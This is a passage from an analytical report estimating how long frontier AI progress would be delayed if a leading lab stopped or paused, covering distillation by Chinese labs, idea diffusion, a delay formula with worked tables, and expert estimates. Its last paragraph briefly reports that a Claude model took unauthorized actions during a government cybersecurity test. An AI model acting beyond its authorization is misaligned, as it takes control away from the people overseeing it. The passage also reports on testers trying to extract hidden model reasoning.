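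IFP's figures are also hard to reconcile. A separate 2026 IFP report gives the US a tenfold compute advantage over China and a lead of about eight months. At 3.25 months per doubling, a tenfold advantage is worth about 10.8 months, and subtracting 6.5 months for distillation leaves a lead of 4.3 months rather than eight. The 13-month estimate uses a 16-fold ratio that compares only the top labs, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the result depends on which ratio is used. The separate report also cites "a US industry estimate" that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the lead. American labs want the government to act against distillation, so they have an interest in a high estimate.

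Other experts are more cautious. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs keep up. AI researcher Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, judged the likely effect of the first distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed to be "very mixed". CNAS replies that these companies face fierce competition at home and would be making a serious mistake if distillation weren't worthwhile. That is a good reason to think distillation is worth its cost, but the cost is small compared with that of training a model from scratch.

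### Drafting

ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting" for everything a follower gains by trailing a leader, including distillation, proven methods, cheaper data and leaked ideas. The term comes from cycling, where a rider behind another faces less wind. In December 2026, ChinaTalk concluded that Chinese labs were six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

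Almost all of the difference comes from IFP's figure for distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole accounts for somewhat more than 6.5 months, but its total includes little beyond distillation. So the other routes, which American rivals mostly rely on, have no real estimate.

American labs made distillation harder in the second half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and do more to detect accounts that harvest answers. According to a Bloomberg report summarized by Fudan University, they and Google also share information about distillation campaigns. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers who tried to extract hidden reasoning succeeded less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

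Anthropic doesn't expect its measures to work forever, and they might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. Both labs' figures measure what gets out, not its effect on Chinese models. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months. If it does, it will be hard to tell how much distillation had helped them, because the US tightened access to chips at about the same time.

### Existing ideas and future ideas

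A withdrawal would affect each route differently.

| Route | What rivals could still get | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Old papers, and more if the lab decided to publish its methods | Papers on later discoveries |
| Staff moves | A wave of experienced researchers if the lab closed, but few during a pause | People with knowledge of the lab's next projects |
| Study of its products | Methods behind models already released | New products to study |
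| Proof that something works | Confidence in approaches the lab has already demonstrated | Early evidence about which new approach deserves investment |
| Shared suppliers | Existing data and environments, perhaps at lower prices | Data and environments that the lab would have commissioned |
| Licenses | In Microsoft's case, rights to OpenAI's existing models | Better models to license |
| Distillation | Answers already collected, and new ones while somebody still sells the last model | A steadily improving teacher |
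| Theft | Old files, which lose value as methods change | Newer secrets |

Existing ideas could spread faster if many researchers left at once. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so staff in San Francisco could move quickly, although trade secret law would still apply. A lab that withdrew because it thought its methods were dangerous would probably not publish them, and might pay its researchers to stay. Anthropic has already redacted much of METR's evidence on how AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

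Distilled copies also remain usable after the original model is gone. CNAS points out that after one Chinese lab has distilled an American model, other labs can distill the Chinese one. If the Chinese model is open-weight, the American lab can't take back the capabilities already copied into it.

The compute needed to match an existing capability also falls quickly. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests that it may fall as much as 60-fold in a year. One commenter thought this estimate was too high and a more common estimate of threefold was too low. Neither figure measures how soon anybody would reach a capability that no model has yet.

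*The Imitation Trap*, from the Chinese AI newsletter AI Under Heaven, describes how ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly said that copying Claude could at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and would make it hard to overtake Claude. ByteDance may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

A leader can also influence what its followers choose to build. A source told the newsletter that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, DeepSeek had been considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and that without ChatGPT it would probably be working on self-driving cars. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and labs no longer need persuading that language models are worth building. But a lab might still need a competitor's example before betting billions of dollars on a new way to train them.

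A distant follower would usually lose more than a close rival if the leader stopped, as a made-up example shows. Lab A makes 10 useful discoveries a year, its close rival B makes 8, and the distant follower C makes 2. Each lab also copies half of what the others find. After A stops, B makes two of the discoveries A would have made, and C copies one of those.

| Useful discoveries per year | Lab B | Lab C |
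|---|---|---|
| Makes by itself | 8 | 2 |
| Copies from A | 5 | 5 |
| Copies from the other remaining lab | 1 | 4 |
| Total while A is active | 14 | 11 |
| Total after A stops | 11 | 7 |
| Loss | 21% | 36% |

The loss would take time to appear. If copying takes six months, both labs would keep picking up A's discoveries for six months after A stopped. During that time, observers might conclude that A's departure had made no difference.

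C can copy from B instead, as long as B remains. If B stopped as well, C would lose much more, since it would have only its own two discoveries a year. If only Anthropic withdrew, Chinese labs would probably copy from other labs' models. When Anthropic released a new model during one of MiniMax's campaigns, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, so it could presumably switch to an OpenAI or Google model quickly too. It would then lose only what it could learn from Claude but not from other models.

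Followers also differ in how much they depend on copying. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that labs inside large technology companies need distillation less because they can use data from the parent company's other products. It noted that Anthropic had not accused any of these labs of distillation. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign, so a lab with plenty of data can evidently still be tempted to distill.

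### From Chinese labs to American rivals

The Chinese estimates can't be applied directly to OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said in an interview that American frontier labs do not distill from each other's models (Froman and McGuire, 2026, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). The labs' terms of service forbid it. That alone is weak evidence that they comply, since Chinese labs broke the same terms, but an American lab would be much easier to sue. If McGuire is right, most of the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation does not apply to American rivals.

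American rivals also have far more chips than Chinese labs and make many more discoveries of their own, which should make them less dependent on any one competitor. But they probably learn from each other more easily through staff moves and conversation, since many of their researchers live in the same area and know each other. They also have the chips to test a rumor properly as soon as they hear it.

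The o1 episode is better evidence of how quickly ideas reach rich, experienced rivals than anything about China. After OpenAI released o1, Google took about three months to release its first reasoning model, and Anthropic took more than five. Nobody knows how much longer they would have taken without o1.

More recent releases have come closer together. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol a month after Anthropic released Fable 5, and scaling01 found that the two companies' scores on Artificial Analysis's index had followed almost the same path. This may be because both labs make similar discoveries at about the same time, or because each quickly picks up what the other has found. If one lab stopped, the other would lose little in the first case but would slow down in the second.

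A month is too short to copy an idea that requires a new basic training run of several months. It might be enough to copy a small change to later stages of training, and Longpre says much of the recent progress comes from work done after a model's first release. Each of the two explanations is probably true of some ideas. Rivals would lose the most from a lab's departure in areas where it was the only one willing to pay for a large experiment.

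## How long a delay follows from each answer?

If a leading lab stopped, the level it would have reached a year later might arrive about one to nine months late. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much rivals would slow down without the lab's future ideas. The lab's chips would probably change the delay by only two or three months.

### A formula for the delay

These figures come from a simple, unpublished formula devised for this report as an illustration. It measures progress in months, where one month of progress is the amount the leader would have made in a month.

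| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The leader's lead over its rivals when it stops, in months |
| H | The number of months for which the leader would have continued |
| r | The rivals' pace without the leader. At 1, they advance one month of progress per month. |
| b | The boost from the leader's chips. At 1, rivals get none of them. |

After H months, the leader would have been L + H months of progress beyond the rivals' present level. Rivals advance r × b months of progress in each month, so they need (L + H) ÷ (r × b) months to get there. The leader would have needed only H months, so

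delay = (L + H) ÷ (r × b) − H

Suppose the leading lab leaves when it is three months ahead, about as long as Google took to follow OpenAI's o1, and that it would otherwise have continued for another year. Its rivals need to make 15 months of progress to reach the point it would have reached in that year. If they keep their old pace and get no extra chips, they get there in 15 months instead of 12, a delay of three months.

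If getting the leader's chips makes rivals 16% faster, they need 12.9 months instead of 15 (15 ÷ 1.16), and the delay falls to 0.9 months. The 16% comes from applying Parrack's rough conversion to a lab that gets a third more compute.

Now suppose losing the leader's ideas slows rivals by 30%. Without the chips, they need 15 ÷ 0.7 = 21.4 months, a delay of 9.4 months. With the chips, their pace is 0.7 × 1.16 = 0.812, so they need 18.5 months, a delay of 6.5 months.

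Rivals might also have to wait for the chips. Anthropic expected to have Colossus 1 within a month, but a contract dispute or a switch to unfamiliar hardware could take much longer. If the chips arrive after six months, rivals with r = 1 will have made six months of progress and will need another 9 ÷ 1.16 = 7.8 months to make the remaining nine months of progress. At r = 0.7, they will have made 4.2 months of progress and will need another 10.8 ÷ 0.812 = 13.3 months.

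| Rivals' pace without the leader | No chips | Chips after six months | Chips at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (r = 1) | 3.0 months | 1.8 months | 0.9 months |
| 30% slower (r = 0.7) | 9.4 months | 7.3 months | 6.5 months |

### Ideas against chips

In the table, the loss of ideas lengthens the delay by about six months, while the chips shorten it by two to three. This ranking depends on the choice of 0.7, for which there is no direct evidence. That value means a loss of 30%, which is between the losses of 21% and 36% in the earlier made-up example.

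The hardest input to estimate is r, because nobody can observe it while the leader is still active. Release dates and test scores give a rough idea of the lead, and research on how compute affects progress gives some support for b. Small changes in r also matter more as r falls. Without the chips, a drop from 1 to 0.9 adds 1.7 months to the delay, and a drop from 0.6 to 0.5 adds five months, bringing the total to 18.

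Chips would matter more than ideas if r were close to 1. At r = 0.86, the boost from the chips almost cancels the loss of ideas (0.86 × 1.16 ≈ 1), so the delay is again about three months. At r = 0.9, the lost ideas add 1.7 months to the three months and the chips remove 2.3, so the delay is 2.4 months.

Chips could also matter more than ideas if the leader had a far larger share of compute. If it had as much as all its rivals combined and they received all of it, their compute would double, which makes b about 1.43 by Parrack's conversion. The delay would then be only three months, even at r = 0.7. If the leader had 60% of the total, its rivals would end up with two and a half times their previous compute, and the delay would be 1.4 months. But a lab that large would have run most of the big experiments, so its rivals would probably lose more ideas as well. No lab was close to this size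 at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had about 28% of the compute used by the five largest labs.

Research done mostly by AI systems would also make the chips more valuable. If AI supplied all the research labor, a third more compute could raise research effort by a third, so b could reach 1.33. Chips would then outweigh lost ideas whenever r was above 0.75. But while compute triples every year, a third more compute can put a rival only about three months ahead of its schedule, which raises the threshold to about 0.83. AI researchers might also raise r by finding some of the missing ideas, unless the departing lab took the best AI researcher with it.

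The boost could also be smaller than 1.16. A forum contributor who helped build a forecasting model explained that its builders assume, partly from interviews and surveys, that ten times the experiment compute would raise research effort 2.5-fold. If the same relation holds for small increases, a third more compute gives b = 1.12. The delay with the chips would then be 1.4 months at r = 1 and 7.1 months at r = 0.7, both about half a month longer than in the table. Uncertainty about r could change the estimate by many times that.

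### A shorter lead and a longer horizon

A three-month lead may be too long for the most closely matched labs, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol a month after Anthropic released Fable 5. The one-year horizon is also a choice, and someone worried about a capability two years away would want a longer one. The next table varies the lead and the horizon in turn.

| Lead and horizon | r = 1, no chips | r = 1, chips at once | r = 0.7, no chips | r = 0.7, chips at once |
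|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 3, H = 12 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| L = 1, H = 12 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| L = 3, H = 24 | 3.0 | −0.1 | 14.6 | 11.4 |

Results are in months, and a negative number means that rivals would reach the same point sooner than the leader would have. A lab with a short lead could therefore speed up progress slightly by leaving, if its rivals lost none of its ideas and gained all its chips.

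The last row corrects the formula by capping the gain from the chips at 3.1 months, because a constant 16% speedup over two years would exceed the three-month limit. Without the cap, the delay at r = 0.7 would be 9.3 months instead of 11.4.

If rivals don't get the chips and r is 1, they stay three months behind the leader's old path, so the delay is the same at any horizon. If r is below 1, they fall further behind every month. Lost ideas matter more for distant capabilities than for near ones, because the chips give rivals a limited head start while a steady loss of ideas keeps adding to the delay.

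Rivals probably would not slow down immediately. If they take six months to absorb the leader's ideas, they will keep receiving its earlier ideas for six months after it stops. If their pace stays at 1 for those six months and then drops to 0.7, they need 6 + 9 ÷ 0.7 = 18.9 months without the chips. The delay is then 6.9 months, instead of 9.4 with a steady loss from the start. If they have the chips from the start, the delay is 3.9 months.

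### When the leader comes back

The delay is harder to calculate if the lab only pauses, because it can still reach the next level itself. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of a lab resuming work. In one, the lab soon catches up to where it would have been, because an underlying curve, such as the growth of compute, determines what it can do. In the other, it continues from where it stopped, so a six-month pause delays it by six months. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

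The two models give very different delays for a leader that is three months ahead and pauses for six. If the lab catches up quickly, the delay lasts only a little longer than the pause and may have disappeared a year later. If it continues at its old pace, rivals with r = 1 overtake it after three months and stay ahead, and the world ends up three months behind where it would have been. At r = 0.7, the formula gives a delay of 9.4 months for a permanent departure without the chips, but a six-month pause cannot cause a delay of more than six months, because the returning leader would reach the same level by then.

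AI Impacts suggests a thought experiment that also bears on r: how much weaker would a model as large as GPT-4 have been if someone had trained it in 2018? If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute was the main limit on progress, and rivals with enough chips would lose little without a leader's ideas. If it would have been far weaker, the methods discovered in between mattered a lot. Nobody had enough chips to try this in 2018, but a lab could run a smaller version of the test now by training models with old methods on modern hardware. MIT FutureTech's work on algorithms took a similar approach.

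### Guesses by people in the field

Most published guesses are informal, and few concern a single lab's departure. None uses r or b, so the values below are inferred from the reasons people gave.

Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, considered what would happen if everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he predicted "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". The remaining companies would take all the investment and much of the talent, so b would be above 1. Progress would slow because the most worried researchers would no longer be working on more capable models, so r would be below 1. If "slight" means r = 0.9, rivals would be 2.4 months late with the chips and 4.7 months late without them.

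Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he isn't neutral, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president. His estimate also supports his decision to work there. But he was describing a larger loss than Anthropic's departure, so he presumably expects even less delay if only Anthropic left. He also said he would like AI to progress more slowly. He thought the same exodus ten years earlier would have slowed it moderately. In his view, the people who worried about safety were often the first to notice what AI could do, though others were not far behind.

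The forum post *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* reaches a similar answer for a different reason. It argues that Anthropic brings powerful AI closer "at least a little", partly because competition pushes OpenAI to release products sooner and with less care. By this argument, r would fall slightly if Anthropic left, even if OpenAI never used Anthropic's ideas. Some of that effect would be on release dates only, since OpenAI might have the same model ready on the same day but spend another month testing it.

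The largest recent guess is the forum contributor's, that progress would take five to ten years longer if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all stopped. The contributor thought everyone else was following these three, pursuing dead ends or not seriously trying. Suppose the capability in question was two years away and the remaining labs were seven months behind, so that L + H is 31 months. For a five-year delay, rivals would have to take 84 months to make those 31 months of progress, so r would have to be 31 ÷ 84 = 0.37. For a ten-year delay, r would have to be 0.22.

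Those figures are for r × b, so r alone would be lower if other labs inherited the chips. The three labs had about 74% of the five largest labs' compute at the end of 2025. If Meta and SpaceXAI had taken over that share, their compute would have nearly quadrupled and b would have been about 2. The loss of ideas would then have caused a delay of five to ten years only if it cut their pace to between 11% and 19% of the leaders'.

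A value this low is hard to reconcile with what other labs have done since. In April 2026, Meta released a model close to the best ones, and Chinese labs run many experiments of their own. But these labs did this while they could learn from the leaders what worked, so their record doesn't rule out a large fall in r. The contributor thought one lab's departure mattered mainly as a step toward stopping all three, so dividing the estimate by three would be misleading.

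Around the end of 2023, another forum contributor guessed that shutting down the same three labs might delay AI as capable as people by a few decades, reasoning that only their leaders seriously believed in building it. Critics replied that investors and other companies already shared this belief. The contributor's reasoning now looks weak, since investors put more than $300 billion into three labs in 2026 alone.

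If a small number of people account for much of the progress, r could be lower than company totals suggest. One contributor guessed that progress would halve if the best 100 to 1,000 of about 25,000 employees at the three labs left. The contributor disclaimed any relevant knowledge, and the estimate rests on assumptions about headcount and how unevenly talent is spread. If it is even roughly right, the delay depends heavily on where a few hundred people go. A departing lab that paid its best researchers to stay would cause a longer delay than one whose researchers joined its rivals, even if the same chips changed hands in both cases.

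### New labs, investors and governments

The formula treats the remaining labs as a fixed group that keeps to its plans. Some of a closed lab's staff would probably start companies, though one forum contributor thought the staff would scatter among many small labs that together would make slower progress than the old one. Reflection AI took about a year to release its first model, so new labs would be unlikely to affect a one-year delay much. They could raise r over two or three years.

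Investment could have a larger effect. Suppose a lab's failure frightens lenders, so rivals' compute grows 2.5-fold in the next year instead of threefold. If three equal rivals each took a third of the failed lab's chips, they would at first have 33% more compute than planned, but only 11% more after a year. By then b would have fallen from 1.16 to about 1.06, and most of the benefit from the chips would be gone.

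Stopping all growth in compute would matter far more than the departure of any lab in the tables. When the forum contributor with the forecasting model stopped growth at the start of 2027, AI that could fully take over programming arrived in 2039 instead of 2030. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 delayed it by only about a year, to March 2031, because labs in the model already had most of the chips they needed by then. A bankruptcy would not stop all construction, but the comparison suggests that a shock to new investment would cause a longer delay the earlier it came.

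Governments might respond too. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would shock policymakers if it closed because it feared human extinction. Its closure might also persuade other labs that they could coordinate. The post concedes that a shutdown probably wouldn't bring about sensible regulation or a joint slowdown by itself. One reader replied that only OpenAI or Anthropic could have this effect, because the public would see the same announcement from a smaller lab as an excuse for losing money.

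A political response would change the delay directly. If rivals paused for three months because of the shutdown, every delay in the tables would rise by three months. Having the chips would shorten the delay by only two months when r is 1, and by about three when r is 0.7. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a year-long pause is, but even a one-in-three chance would add four months to the average delay, which is more than rivals could gain from the chips.

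Rivals may speed up instead. Karnofsky thinks they would welcome Anthropic's departure, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that each lab may consider itself more careful than the others and conclude that it should continue. Such a lab might even respond to a rival's withdrawal by working faster, to keep a less careful company from taking the lead.

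Yet many people inside the labs want to slow down. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international way of limiting the pace of AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One forum contributor thought that a three-month pause by Anthropic would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and DeepMind, whose chief executives had reportedly said they would stop if others did. Another thought that a pause by one lab was very unlikely to spread and that a lab could try it only once.

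OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government cybersecurity test (Fortune, 2026). Each company was responding mainly to failures of its own models, so the overlap is weak evidence that one lab would stop because another had.
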